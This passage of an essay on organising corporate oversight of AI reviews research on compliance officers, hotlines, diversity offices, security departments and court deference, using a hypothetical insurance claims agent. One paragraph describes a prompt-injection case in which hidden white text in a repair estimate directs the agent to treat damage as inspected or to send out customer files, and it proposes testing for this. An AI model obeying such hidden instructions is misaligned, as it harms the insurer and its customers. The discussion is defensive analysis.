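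The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) describes how a hotline tip at the chemical company Chemours led to the departure of its chief executive and chief financial officer, and later to federal investigations. Single cases like this can't show how often hotlines work, and a hotline that prevented trouble would rarely make the news.

In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stubben and Welch found that companies whose staff reported more had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. According to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*, a rise of one standard deviation in use of the reporting system went with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% less in settlements. The reports may let managers fix problems early, or staff may report more where they trust their managers, and such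 companies may get into less trouble anyway. Either way, a rising number of reports is poor evidence that a company is getting worse, which directors should remember when a quarterly report shows more AI incidents.

In a survey Soltes cites, tips uncovered nearly 40% of misconduct cases, and the frauds they exposed had lasted a median of 17 months, compared with 24 months for those that outside auditors found. Hotlines depend on witnesses, however. A colleague at the next desk may notice when a human adjuster underpays claims, but an AI claims agent has no such colleague. A company that relied on its existing hotline to learn about AI errors would probably hear about very few of them.

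### Senior compliance officers and foreign bribes

Liu, Xu and Liu (2021), in *To control or to compromise*, found that the higher a company's chief compliance officer (CCO) ranked in the management team, the more likely the company was to have violated the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. Companies with high-ranking CCOs also paid higher audit fees, even where no violation had occurred.

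Liu and colleagues concluded that promoting the CCO allows more aggressive compliance policies, making the promotion a "compromise" rather than a "control". They think auditors recognize this risk and charge more because of it. Their argument resembles the claim that chief risk officers led banks into riskier trades. But at least three other explanations fit the same findings.

Companies in trouble may promote their chief compliance officers. In The Practice's *The Chief Compliance Officer* (2016), the law professor Michele DeStefano reports that the head of a legal department told her a number of the first companies to create compliance departments did so while resolving "a major mishap or high-profile problem". If promotions work the same way, the bribery comes first and the company promotes its chief compliance officer in response.

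A company's line of business could also explain both the senior CCO and the higher audit fees. An oil company that needs permits in twenty countries has far more chances to bribe an official than a supermarket chain in Ohio. It also has more need for a senior CCO, and its audit costs more. Line of business seems to explain the audit fees at least as well as Liu and colleagues' explanation does.

The third possibility is that a powerful CCO uncovers more bribery. A bribe enters the statistics only if someone finds it, and a CCO with enough rank may both find it and persuade the company to confess. The company would then look worse than a competitor whose junior CCO never learned about its own bribes.

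Researchers would need the dates of the bribes to separate these explanations. Bribes that mostly stopped before the promotion would suggest repair, while bribes that began afterwards would make Liu and colleagues' reading much more believable. Studies that compare AI incidents at companies with and without a chief AI officer will face the same problem. If the insurer appoints one in March and reports three times as many wrong payments by June, the agent may be making more errors, or the company may be counting more of them.

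### Assigned responsibility against training

Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, avoided this difficulty by using an outcome that employers had to record whether or not they had staff working on it. Larger private employers in the United States report to the federal government each year how many people of each sex and race hold each broad type of job. Kalev and colleagues obtained these reports for 708 workplaces from 1971 to 2002, and asked the employers when they had introduced seven measures to increase diversity among managers. They compared each workplace before and after it introduced a measure, allowing for changes that affected all workplaces in a given year.

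The table shows each group's average share of managers in the year an employer adopted a measure, followed by the researchers' estimate of that share with the measure in place.

| Measure | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity committee or task force | 23.0% → 26.2% | 1.4% → 1.8% | 2.0% → 2.2% |
| Full-time diversity staff | 15.7% → 17.1% | 1.4% → 1.6% | 2.1% → 2.4% |
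| Affirmative action plan | 13.2% → 14.2% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.5% |
| Mentoring | 21.6% → 21.5% | 1.7% → 2.1% | 2.1% → 2.2% |
| Networking | 19.3% → 20.6% | 1.4% → 1.4% | 2.0% → 1.8% |
| Rating managers on diversity | 16.0% → 16.8% | 1.7% → 1.7% | 2.4% → 2.2% |
| Diversity training | 19.4% → 19.4% | 1.7% → 1.6% | 2.2% → 2.3% |

The first three measures, which make a particular person or group responsible for progress, had the most consistent results. Training had no clear benefit for any group, and black women's share fell slightly after it, though it was associated with gains for white women where the employer had also assigned responsibility to someone. Popularity was a poor guide to effectiveness, since by 2002, 39% of the workplaces had adopted training, while fewer than 20% had a committee and only 11% had full-time staff.

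The gains were modest. A committee raised black women's share of management by nearly a third, but only from 1.4% to 1.8%. The federal category of "managers" also includes fairly junior ones, so the data can't show whether anyone became an executive.

Employers chose their own measures, so an executive who became concerned about diversity might have set up a committee and promoted more women in the same year. Kalev and colleagues ran several checks for this, and the results held when they looked only at employers that adopted a given measure at some point, and when they allowed for unknown events in the two or three years before adoption, such as a looming lawsuit. These checks would miss a change in an executive's attitude in the year of adoption itself, but such changes would not easily explain why committees so often worked when training didn't.

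The affirmative action plans that the government required from federal contractors show what assigned responsibility can involve. Each year the employer had to count its workforce, compare it with the people available in the labour market, set goals and a timetable, and put in charge an official with authority and access to top management. Earlier research by Jonathan Leonard found that employers almost never reached these goals, but that setting them was still associated with more hiring of the groups concerned. A target for wrong payments could therefore be somewhat useful to an insurer even if it turned out to be unrealistic.

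A small result from Soltes points in the same direction. Company replies about the invoices had an 18% chance of treating the matter as serious when a named person signed them, compared with about 4% when unsigned. Perhaps people take more care over an answer with their name on it, though a company might also have a named person reply because it already thinks the matter is serious.

These findings count against the strongest version of Meyer and Rowan's theory. On average, diversity offices at American employers came with real changes in who got management jobs, even though employers had legal reasons to set them up for show and some no doubt did. The findings do fit the evidence on bank risk officers, since in both cases the effect seems to depend on what the specialist wants.

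### Outside attention

In Kalev and colleagues' data, government reviews of employers' compliance with affirmative action rules increased diversity for white women and black men. Signing a federal contract, which made an employer subject to those rules, did not by itself increase diversity. Lawsuits came before gains for white women, black women and black men. Bromley and Powell expected tougher inspection to produce more activity without better results. Results probably improved in this case because reviewers could look up the outcome in a table of numbers. An insurance examiner who receives only policies and sign-offs cannot check outcomes this way.

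Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied a similar question under environmental law. They found that whether organizations kept their promises to police themselves depended heavily on what regulators did. According to Ruvinsky, in *Virtue or Else*, monitoring mattered more than threats. Short added that activists can provide "another set of eyeballs", so not all of the monitoring has to come from the government.

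Short and Toffel also found that organizations with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to keep their promises. Self-regulation therefore works worst where regulators most want it to, and Short and Toffel concluded that it can't replace ordinary enforcement. If the same pattern holds for AI, a voluntary AI program at an insurer with a long history of mishandling claims deserves less trust than an identical program at a careful insurer.

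AI decisions are harder for outsiders to observe than pollution, though. Environmental inspectors can visit a plant, and campaigners can sometimes measure its pollution. When the claims agent underpays a customer, the neighbours can't see it. Outsiders could monitor the agent only if the insurer gave them a sample of its decisions, or if someone collected enough complaints to notice a pattern.

### The dispute over reporting lines

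Most of the argument among compliance professionals is about whether the chief compliance officer should report to the general counsel, the chief executive or the board. Burke, a law professor and compliance officer, dates one well-known exchange to 2010. Ben Heineman, a former general counsel of General Electric, argued that compliance was mostly process management, and that a strong general counsel with the chief executive's trust should run it. Donna Boehme, a compliance consultant, replied that compliance overlaps with legal, human resources and audit, and that most of the skills it needs have nothing to do with law.

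Burke sides with Boehme. His best argument is a case in which the CCO wants to tell a regulator about a possible violation and the general counsel wants to wait for more evidence. Both positions may be defensible, but if the CCO works for the general counsel, the chief executive may hear only one of them. The insurer could easily face this choice. A count of underpayments could help customers who sue, so a legal department in charge of AI oversight might prefer that staff not count them too carefully.

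DeStefano argues against separating compliance from the legal department, based on interviews with a non-random sample of 70 general counsels and compliance officers. She argues that a new title doesn't bring influence, and that a chief executive may keep listening to the general counsel regardless of the organization chart. Colleagues may also avoid a compliance officer who has no duty to keep their secrets. She thinks separation could make a company less transparent, because courts more readily protect a conversation as legal advice when a compliance officer from another department asks a lawyer for that advice. Separation might also create "a false sense of complacency", much like the organizational licensing that Pernell and colleagues suspected at banks.

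The Practice also summarises work by Rosen, Parker and Nielsen, who compared compliance programs under lawyers with programs under other professionals. This is closer to evidence on placement than the rest of the dispute. Companies with a lawyer in charge worried more about breaking rules and felt that regulators were watching them more closely. But the lawyers were worse at building programs and procedures that prevent violations. They also tended to follow the company's lead, supporting compliance where the company was committed to it and sometimes helping it resist regulation where it was not. If that pattern holds, moving AI oversight into the legal department might amplify the company's existing attitude toward compliance.

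In practice, compliance most often reports to the legal department. Burke cites 2024 figures from the recruiting firm BarkerGilmore, in which 53% of chief compliance officers at public companies reported to the general counsel, 30% to the chief executive and only 1% to the board. (All the percentages he gives for public companies add up to 90, so some answers are missing.) At private companies, 43% reported to the general counsel and 43% to the chief executive. Nicodemus, the editor of Compliance Week, reports that 39% of 322 respondents said compliance reported to legal, 34% to the chief executive, 21% to a board committee and 17% to the full board. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Smaller companies and heavily regulated ones were more likely to put compliance directly under the chief executive.

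In a survey by the trade publication Corporate Compliance Insights, described by Burke, 27% of compliance officers who reported to a legal department rated that arrangement ineffective, more than twice the share for any other reporting line. Those who reported to the chief executive or the board rated theirs highest. Among officers who considered their reporting line effective, 72% were highly satisfied with their jobs, compared with 40% of those who considered it ineffective.

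These figures measure working conditions and provide very little evidence about misconduct. A CCO may like reporting to the chief executive because of the prestige, or because nobody in between edits the reports, and only the second would plausibly reduce violations. A chief executive who cares about the law is also more likely to want the CCO to report directly to them, so companies with the "effective" arrangement might behave better even if the CCO still reported to legal. Unhappy compliance officers matter somewhat, since a company that keeps losing them will struggle to do the work. But neither side of the dispute compares violations before and after a company changed the reporting line.

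Peter Driscoll, who then ran the Securities and Exchange Commission's inspections, said in 2020 that there was "no easy answer" to the question of whom a chief compliance officer should report to. He said the right arrangement depended on the firm's size, leadership and culture and on the officer's experience. But he insisted that the officer have a direct line to senior management and enough authority to make a difference. This advice is sensible and probably transfers to AI oversight better than a rule about whom the overseer should report to.

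### Compliance committees on the board

A reporting line to the board is useful only if directors have time to deal with what is reported. For *Board Compliance*, Armour, Garrett and colleagues (2020) examined public filings and corporate prosecutions and spoke with directors. They concluded that boards remain quite reluctant to supervise compliance more actively. Lack of time is one obstacle. Another may be that the usual ways of paying executives and directors can make spending on long-term compliance unattractive.

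Some boards assign compliance to the audit committee, which every public company must already have to oversee its auditor and financial controls. Others set up a separate compliance committee. Armour and colleagues point out that most legal compliance has little to do with financial reporting, so an audit committee may lack the time and knowledge for it. The Conference Board's survey found that boards also tend to assign AI to the audit committee. The same objection applies there, since directors who understand financial statements may not know what error rate is reasonable for an AI claims agent.

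Armour and colleagues studied which companies set up compliance committees and why more companies don't. Their study doesn't show whether the committees reduce violations, which would be difficult to find out because companies don't have to disclose much about their compliance work.

Their main example is Wells Fargo, where branch staff under heavy pressure to sell signed customers up for products without their consent. The bank eventually fired more than 5,000 employees, and in 2018 the Federal Reserve restricted its growth. As Soltes notes, the bank's hotline had already received numerous reports about the false accounts, but its officers did nothing about them. A board committee might have helped if it had read those reports and been willing to change the sales targets, which were making the bank money.

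### What AI oversight could borrow

The diversity offices were trying to improve a figure that the law required companies to report. This is probably their most important advantage over AI oversight, because few insurers have to report how often an AI system pays the wrong amount. An insurer could calculate that rate from its adjusters' recalculations, but the people counting the errors should preferably not work for the overseer, since an overseer judged by the error rate has a reason to find fewer errors.

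Dedicated staff are rarer. Kalev and colleagues counted only employers with full-time diversity staff, whereas companies often add AI oversight to the existing duties of a CISO or a compliance officer, so the study provides no evidence that part-time oversight works. It does support committees, which cost little and whose members had other jobs. A good diversity task force brought together people from different departments who could change how their own departments hired and promoted. For the claims agent, the equivalent would include the head of claims and an adjuster who sees the agent's work. A council of lawyers and security staff that approves new systems and never reviews old ones would have little in common with such a task force.

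Seniority seems less useful on its own, given the bribery study. At some companies an overseer may need a high rank to get a payment limit lowered, but rank without the authority to get limits lowered would have little effect beyond changing who attends meetings.

AI oversight also has to work much faster than any of these departments did. The share of women in management shifts over years, so a committee could influence it with one review a year. With annual reviews of the claims agent, a committee could learn about a change eleven months after it happened, even if it had the right members and a good error count.

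## Evidence on security departments

Security departments already work at the speed that AI oversight needs. Security staff watch a company's systems every day and can cut off a hijacked account within minutes of noticing it, while a compliance committee may meet once a quarter. In the IANS survey, CISOs were mainly responsible for AI at about a quarter of the smaller companies.

### The argument for security

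Security staff keep logs, which are automatic records of which account did what on which system. They have a procedure for incidents, and often someone on call who is allowed to disconnect a system before any committee has met. They also attack their own company's defences to find weak points. An insurer could apply all of these practices to an AI agent that handles claims. The logs would show which files the agent opened and which payments it ordered, and the person on call could revoke its permission to make payments.

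Security departments also get feedback from attackers, who tend to find a badly protected server sooner or later, whereas a useless compliance policy can go unnoticed for years. *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) matched each of 102 American organizations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020, in which criminals typically lock a victim's files and demand money, with an organization of similar size in the same industry that had not disclosed one. In 2018, both groups had products for about 1.5 of the five basic security functions in a US government framework. By 2022, the attacked organizations covered 2.4 functions and the others 1.9. The attacked organizations may have learned from the attacks, but the study doesn't show whether the products they added stopped later ones.

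Companies also respond to attacks in ways largely unrelated to their defences. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches* that firms were about two percentage points more likely to advertise cybersecurity jobs after a breach, with a similar increase for legal and public relations jobs. Heavy media attention shifted recruitment toward security staff.

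This kind of feedback works only for failures the company hears about. Companies hear about ransomware because the criminals have to announce themselves to get paid. If the claims agent leaves labour costs out of its payments, nobody has a similar reason to tell the insurer.

Security departments also differ in their tools. In Hajizada and colleagues' data, only about 27% of firms had software that gathers security logs in one place and analyses them. The true share could be higher because the database may miss some products, but an insurer should still check what its own security department does before giving it oversight of the claims agent.

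### Symbolic and substantive security in hospitals

Having security tools doesn't guarantee fewer breaches. *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013. It used public lists to identify 938 data breaches, meaning unauthorized access to sensitive data by outsiders or staff, malicious or not. It also counted how many of ten security technologies each hospital had, from firewalls and antivirus software to fingerprint scanners.

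Angst and colleagues expected these tools to help only "substantive adopters", hospitals that had built security into their daily work. "Symbolic adopters" would have the tools mainly for appearances. A list of software can't show which type a hospital is, so the researchers inferred it from the breaches.

Angst and colleagues used a growth mixture model, which assumes that the hospitals fall into two hidden groups, each with its own curve for how the chance of a breach changes over the years. The model estimates the pair of curves that best fits the recorded breaches and each hospital's probability of belonging to each group. In a separate step, they examined which hospital traits were associated with group membership. They called the group with the steeply rising curve "symbolic."

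Hospitals in the symbolic group tended to be smaller, older, for-profit and religious, to belong to smaller chains, and to be slower to adopt new technology. The researchers had predicted all of this, partly because small hospitals have less money and attract less scrutiny. They had also predicted that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, because those hospitals are mainly interested in training and research, but found the opposite.

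Across both groups, hospitals with more security tools had more breaches. Among substantive adopters, this difference was present from the start and did not grow significantly. Among symbolic adopters, the tools made no clear difference at first, but the chance of a breach then rose faster at hospitals with more of them. So even substantive adopters got no measurable protection from extra tools, but their chance of a breach stayed fairly flat while the symbolic adopters' chance climbed.

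| Year | Hospitals with a recorded breach | Share of all hospitals | Predicted extra chance of a breach for symbolic adopters (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 9 | 0.2% | 0.3 (not significant) |
| 2006 | 202 | 5.0% | 1.5 |
| 2007 | 37 | 0.7% | 3.3 |
| 2009 | 65 | 1.2% | 9.2 |
| 2011 | 135 | 2.4% | 20.2 |
| 2013 | 121 | 2.1% | 37.8 |

The last row suggests that the symbolic group was very small. If its members had at least a 38% chance of a breach in 2013, the group could have included at most about 320 hospitals, or roughly one hospital in twenty, because only 121 hospitals were breached. If buying security for appearances was common, most hospitals that did it must have been in the group the researchers called substantive.

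How the researchers counted breaches may also have shaped the groups. When a hospital chain had a breach, they counted every hospital in the chain as breached, because most hospitals shared an electronic patient index with the rest of their chain. An earlier study by Kwon and Johnson, which apparently did not count this way, found 234 breached hospitals between 2005 and 2010, compared with 515 in this study. For-profit ownership was by far the yes-or-no trait most strongly associated with the symbolic group, and for-profit hospitals tended to belong to large chains. The symbolic group may therefore partly reflect a few chains that had several breaches, although belonging to a large chain by itself made a hospital slightly less likely to be placed in that group.

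The label "symbolic" is an interpretation, because nobody observed whether staff at these hospitals used their security tools. Symbolic adoption would produce a rising number of breaches, but so would bad luck, old computers or a shortage of money. *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows* (Roddel, 2018) reports that Angst advised hospitals to combine new technology with training and new procedures. The advice is sensible, but the hospital study had no data on training.

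### Why better security can mean more recorded breaches

In a University of Alberta article, Block, one of the researchers, compared symbolic adopters to people who put up an alarm company's sign but never turn on the alarm. She said symbolic adopters have fewer breaches than serious adopters in the short term, because the sign deters burglars for a while and serious adopters make mistakes while learning a new system.

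The published results barely support this. The two groups did not differ significantly in 2005, which had only nine recorded breaches, and the symbolic group had the higher predicted chance of a breach in every year from 2006 onward. Hospitals with more tools had more breaches, which is the finding that needs explaining.

One possible explanation is that hospitals buy tools after a breach, as the ransomware victims did. Angst and colleagues checked for this by comparing tools in one year with breaches in later years, then breaches in one year with tools in later years. Their results hardly changed. They suggested instead that publicity about advanced security attracts hackers who want to show off, but they did not test this.

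Hospital size probably explains part of the link between tools and breaches. Large hospitals had more of both, and they have more records to steal and more staff who can lose a laptop. Angst and colleagues used size to predict which group a hospital belonged to but did not adjust for it when they estimated the effect of tools within each group.

Better detection could produce the same pattern. One of the ten technologies was intrusion detection, which is meant to find attacks that would otherwise go unnoticed. Angst and colleagues cited an estimate that people discover only one breach in ten, and knew of no good way to correct for the rest. If that estimate is about right, a hospital that went from finding 10% of its breaches to finding 20% would double its recorded number without becoming less safe.

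*Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, a study of Israeli companies by Gandal, Moore and colleagues, shows how much the method matters. It used a compulsory government survey from 2020 and 2021. In the raw answers, companies with more security measures had handled more attacks. The researchers then used an instrumental variable, something that affects how many measures a company has but should have no other connection with whether it suffers an attack. Their variable was whether a company had fully carried out a government security directive from 2017, two years or more before the attacks in question.

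With this method, the relationship reversed. Gandal and colleagues estimated that for the companies most attractive to attackers, six basic measures, such as strong passwords and up-to-date software, cut the yearly chance of having to handle an attack from 80% to 42%.

The true effect may well be smaller. Companies that had fully carried out the directive had only about one more of the survey's 20 measures than other companies (15.8 against 14.7). After adjusting for size, industry and similar traits, the method attributes all of the remaining difference in attacks to those measures. If the same companies were also more careful in ways the survey didn't cover, the method overstates the effect of each measure. The broader finding that careful companies have fewer attacks to handle is easier to believe, especially since better detection would have led them to report more.

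Researchers sometimes interpret a high number of breaches as a good sign. In *Do the Roles of the CEO and CFO Differ*, Haislip, Lim and Pinsker (2017) found that large and mid-sized American companies were more likely to report a breach if they had a technology committee on the board or a chief executive with a background in IT, and less likely to if their chief financial officer had such a background. They concluded that the committees and chief executives helped companies detect breaches, while the financial officers helped prevent them.

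They had predicted both results, but this kind of reasoning can be used to count almost any number as a success for the expert. The evidence is also thin, since only about five of the 127 reported breaches were at companies with a technology committee and about four were at companies with an IT-trained financial officer. None of the differences was significant before statistical adjustments. A later study, *The Impact of Executives’ IT Expertise on Reported Data Security Breaches*, used data up to 2017 and linked IT expertise in chief executives to fewer breaches.

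Executives' incentives can also affect reporting. Gao (2023) found in *Essays on the Rise of Digital Upper Echelons* that public companies disclosed breaches to the Securities and Exchange Commission sooner when they paid their digital executives more, and later when they paid their other executives more.

The number of reported incidents is therefore a poor way to judge an AI overseer. Suppose two insurers each use an AI agent that pays 1,000 claims incorrectly every month. One insurer's overseer waits for complaints and records ten incidents. The other has adjusters recalculate a large sample of payments and records 200. A board comparing only these totals would reward the first overseer, and the second could improve its score by checking fewer claims. Directors should at least ask how many decisions the overseer checked. Planting errors, much as Soltes sent test messages to hotlines, would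 also show what share of mistakes the overseer finds.

### Certification, central control and reporting lines

Studies of how companies organize security face the same problem with reported breaches, and some use other outcomes. A company can be certified under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, if an outside auditor confirms that it follows the standard. NTNU, a Norwegian university, summarizes an analysis of how certification affected the technical security of Norway's power-grid operators. The analysis predicted a clear benefit for small operators, was inconclusive for medium-sized ones and indicated a negative effect for large ones. Small operators may have had few procedures before, while large ones may have spent time on paperwork that their technicians didn't need. A certificate alone is weak evidence of how secure a large company is.

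The evidence for central control is more encouraging. Maryland Smith's *How To Guard Against Cyber Attacks* (2020) describes a four-year study of 504 American universities and colleges. Those that made IT decisions centrally had fewer breaches, and the difference was larger at universities with many different systems and vendors. The researchers argued that a central office can afford specialists whom a single department can't, and can warn everyone else when one department discovers a weakness. A central office would probably also detect more of the breaches that occur, which would raise its count, so the lower number is fairly persuasive. However, universities that centralize may differ in other ways.

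A company with dozens of AI agents could benefit similarly. If one department noticed that a vendor's new language model accepted undated photographs, a central office could alert every other department that used the model. But the first department would notice the problem only if someone there knew what a valid claim looks like.

There is much less evidence on whether the CISO should report to the CIO. The usual worry is that such a CISO has to criticize the boss's projects, which could easily include an AI agent the CIO bought. In a 2021 survey by ISACA, an association for IT audit and security professionals, confidence in detecting attacks hardly depended on whether the security team reported to a CISO or a CIO, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But confidence is a weak measure, since a team that misses attacks may still feel confident.

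Gao compared the financial performance of companies whose CISOs reported inside and outside IT. Companies with more security awareness tended to have lower operating income, but this link was weaker where the CISO reported outside IT. That could give a chief executive a reason to prefer reporting outside IT, but it doesn't show that this arrangement prevents breaches, let alone AI mistakes.

### Three failures of the claims agent

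Security tools mostly look for intruders, harmful software and data leaving the company, but the claims agent can do harm without any of these. Hajizada and colleagues list typical product categories: firewalls, antivirus programs, email filters, controls on who can log in, and software for analysing logs.

A fraudster could hide a sentence in a repair estimate, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to treat the damage as already inspected. Security staff are the right people to worry about this because there is an attacker, but their usual tools would probably miss it. The estimate contains no harmful software, so the antivirus program lets it through. The agent has permission to read the file and order the payment, so the logs show an ordinary claim. An alarm would be more likely if the hidden sentence told the agent to send other customers' files to an outside address,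 because data loss prevention software looks for such transfers. However, only 5% of the firms in Hajizada and colleagues' data had that software.

A security team's practice of attacking its own defences would help more here than its tools. A tester could submit estimates with hidden instructions, see which instructions the agent follows, and repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model. Of the three failures, this is the one where a security team that runs such tests has a real advantage over other departments.

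When the agent leaves out labour costs, every payment still goes from the right account to the right customer, so the usual security tools have nothing to detect. This would not have counted as an incident in the Israeli survey, whose definition required a malicious attacker. Security staff might see in their records that the vendor had updated the agent, but they couldn't tell from the version number that the new version leaves out labour. An adjuster who recalculated a few payments would probably spot the mistake within a day.

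Worse service to one group of customers is harder still to notice. The agent might refer claims in clumsy English to a human adjuster much more often than other claims, so that people who learned English late in life wait three weeks longer for their money. Each referral would look reasonable, since the agent is supposed to refer doubtful claims. Someone would have to compare waiting times between groups to see the problem. Security logs normally record accounts and files, not how well a customer writes. Security staff may even resist collecting such information, because they would have to protect every extra copy of personal data. They would almost certainly miss this failure unless another department told them.

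Security could still run the response to all three failures if other people supplied the measurements. Adjusters could report wrong payments through the system that security uses for break-ins, and the person on call could act the same day. The insurer would have to widen its definition of an incident to include harm without an attacker. It would also have to give the person on call milder options than disconnecting the agent, such as sending all estimates with separate labour costs back to adjusters. Someone else would need to take over these reports during a serious cyberattack, when the security team will have no time for them.

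## Court records and audits of what outsiders accept as proof

Whichever department oversees AI also has to satisfy people outside the company. A large customer may send a questionnaire before signing a contract, a state examiner may request the written AI program, and the company's liability insurer may want to see an AI policy before quoting a price. After something goes wrong, a judge may have to decide whether the company took reasonable care. None of these people can watch the hypothetical claims agent at work for a month, so they accept more limited evidence, and the department has a strong reason to produce that evidence first. If a signed policy satisfies the examiner, the department gets no extra credit outside the company for the hours adjusters spend recalculating payments.

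Meyer and Rowan mostly took outsiders' expectations as given. The legal sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that companies help to create them.

### How companies came to define compliance

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work, but neither it nor the related employment laws required employers to set up any particular office or procedure. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, argued that managers filled the gap with structures of their own, and that lawyers and judges gradually came to treat those structures as compliance. She called this "legal endogeneity", because the meaning of the law comes from inside the organizations it regulates. Hetzler (2018), in *Working Law*, a review of the book, explains that the process has six stages. They run roughly as follows:

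1. Personnel managers, lawyers and consultants interpret an ambiguous law and tell employers what will protect them.
2. Employers adopt the recommended policies, grievance procedures and offices, which spread until hardly any large employer lacks them.
3. Managers turn legal questions into management questions. Racism becomes a personality conflict, for example, and "diversity" expands to include diversity of dress style.
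4. People start to use the structures in disputes. Employees take complaints to the internal procedure instead of a court, and employers' lawyers cite the procedure as a defence.
5. Judges treat the structures as relevant, and eventually accept their mere existence as evidence that nobody discriminated.
6. The companies' version of compliance is now part of the law, so other employers copy it for good legal reasons.

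This account doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith. Most federal judges have held leadership roles in organizations and represented large ones as lawyers, so they may see a grievance procedure as a sign of a well-run company.

AI oversight seems to be around the second stage. Most large companies report having AI policies, but courts have rarely had to decide what those policies prove.

Hetzler objects that Edelman admits symbolic structures sometimes work but doesn't clearly explain when. The complaint is fair, especially since Kalev and colleagues found that diversity committees and full-time diversity staff were associated with more women and black men in management. But researchers can test the fifth stage without settling whether the structures work, because they only need to find out whether judges ask that question.

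### A thousand court opinions

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, examined a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred from an employer's structures that it had not discriminated. Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to study which side won.

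The researchers sorted the opinions in a legal database by date and took every fiftieth one, moving to the next if it didn't decide a discrimination claim. Law students with at least 100 hours of training then recorded how the judges treated 45 types of structure, from antidiscrimination policies to layoff plans. They counted it as deference when a judge used a structure as evidence of fair treatment without asking whether it worked, or despite strong evidence that it didn't. Even a brief check meant a ruling was not counted as deference, so the figures probably understate how often judges took structures on trust.

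In the district courts, where cases begin, 20% to 30% of opinions in the 1970s and 1980s involved deference to at least one structure. By 1999 the share was above 35%. In the appeals courts, the researchers found no deference before 1980, but by the mid-1990s almost 30% of opinions involved it.

In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, an employee who accused her immediate supervisor of harassment pointed out that company policy required her to report it to him. The policy also did not promise to protect her from retaliation. The court acknowledged the problem with the reporting rule but ruled for the company, writing that "any reasonable policy will do". In *Grubb v. W. A. Foote Memorial Hospital*, an appeals court held it against a dismissed man that he hadn't used the grievance procedure, although the personnel director had told him it would be useless. The hospital described his dismissal as part of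 a reduction in staff, but he was the only person to lose his job.

The table shows how often judges treated structures in each way. The last column, calculated from Krieger and colleagues' estimates, gives an employee's chance of winning at least part of the case, starting from an even chance and adding one structure of each kind.

| How the judge treated the structure | Average number per opinion | Employee's chance of winning something |
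|---|---|---|
| Accepted it without real scrutiny | 0.40 | 25% |
| Checked it and found it adequate | 0.22 | 23% |
| Checked it and found it inadequate | 0.20 | 99% |

Judges accepted about as many structures without checking them as they checked. Employers won nearly as many cases when the structure went unchecked as when it passed a check, so they had little to gain in court from proving that their structures worked.

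Judges may have decided for the employer first and mentioned the grievance procedure afterwards to support the decision. Krieger and colleagues can't rule this out, but they doubt it explains everything. The link held when they compared opinions by the same judge, and it was strongest among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. It also held when employers asked to win without a trial, a stage at which judges may not draw inferences in the employer's favour. The researchers think judges often don't notice they are making an inference. They cite a 2013 experiment by Kaiser and colleagues, in which white and male participants considered a company fairer if its description mentioned diversity structures, even when they also read facts showing that women or minorities had been disadvantaged there.

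None of these comparisons measured how strong each employee's case was. Weak cases could produce part of the pattern, because when an employee has little evidence, the lawyer may never challenge the grievance procedure, so the judge has no reason to examine it and the employer wins anyway. This matters less for Edelman's theory, because other employers read the opinions. If companies with unexamined procedures keep winning, employers will conclude that they don't need better ones.

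It's uncertain whether courts will treat AI oversight the same way. Edelman and colleagues found that judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout and when the judge had to rule on something nobody could observe, such as an employer's motives. An expert can recalculate a claims payment, so a judge can check it more easily than a manager's motives. But a customer whose payment is $300 short has very little clout and probably won't sue at all.

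### Krawiec's three conditions

Krawiec (2019), in *Let's Talk*, applied Edelman's work to financial regulation. She took from it that compliance tends to become symbolic when the law is ambiguous, nobody has a clear way to measure results, and companies rely on legal intermediaries (professionals who interpret the law for them). People had long known that banks influence laws by lobbying before they pass. Krawiec argued that banks can also influence them afterwards, by deciding what compliance looks like in practice.

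AI law is currently ambiguous. The EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the "necessary competence", and Colorado's law requires records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance". Neither phrase specifies how many payments the insurer should check. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI*, businesses worried about the Act's original August 2026 deadline because there were too few standards and technical guidelines.

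The EU has since postponed that deadline, which leaves time to write the standards. It also gives companies more time to settle on their own reading of the Act, and a regulator may find it awkward to reject a practice that every large insurer has followed for a year. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU mainly gave itself more time. She objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, not that it demands the wrong evidence, but a delay solves neither problem.

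Some AI systems have a clearer outcome measure than others. An insurer that uses AI to process claims can count wrong payments, but a company whose AI drafts letters or ranks job applicants may first have to agree on what makes a letter good or a ranking fair. Even for insurance claims, the law rarely requires a count, so an examiner may not see a figure that the insurer could easily produce.

Legal intermediaries are plentiful. Passador (2025) describes how the AI Act expands the work of board secretaries, compliance officers and in-house lawyers. Compliance officers will conduct impact assessments and manage reports to regulators, while in-house lawyers negotiate contractual safeguards and work out who is liable. Consultants, auditors and software vendors also sell advice on the Act. Many of these people are good at their jobs, but they are mostly experts in legal obligations. A lawyer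 who reads that the insurer must "monitor" a system will know what evidence a regulator has accepted before, but probably not that undated photographs have started to get through.

AI oversight therefore clearly meets two of Krawiec's conditions and partly meets the one about outcomes. A single company can start counting errors, but it can't make the law clearer or do without lawyers.

### What the rules require in December 2026

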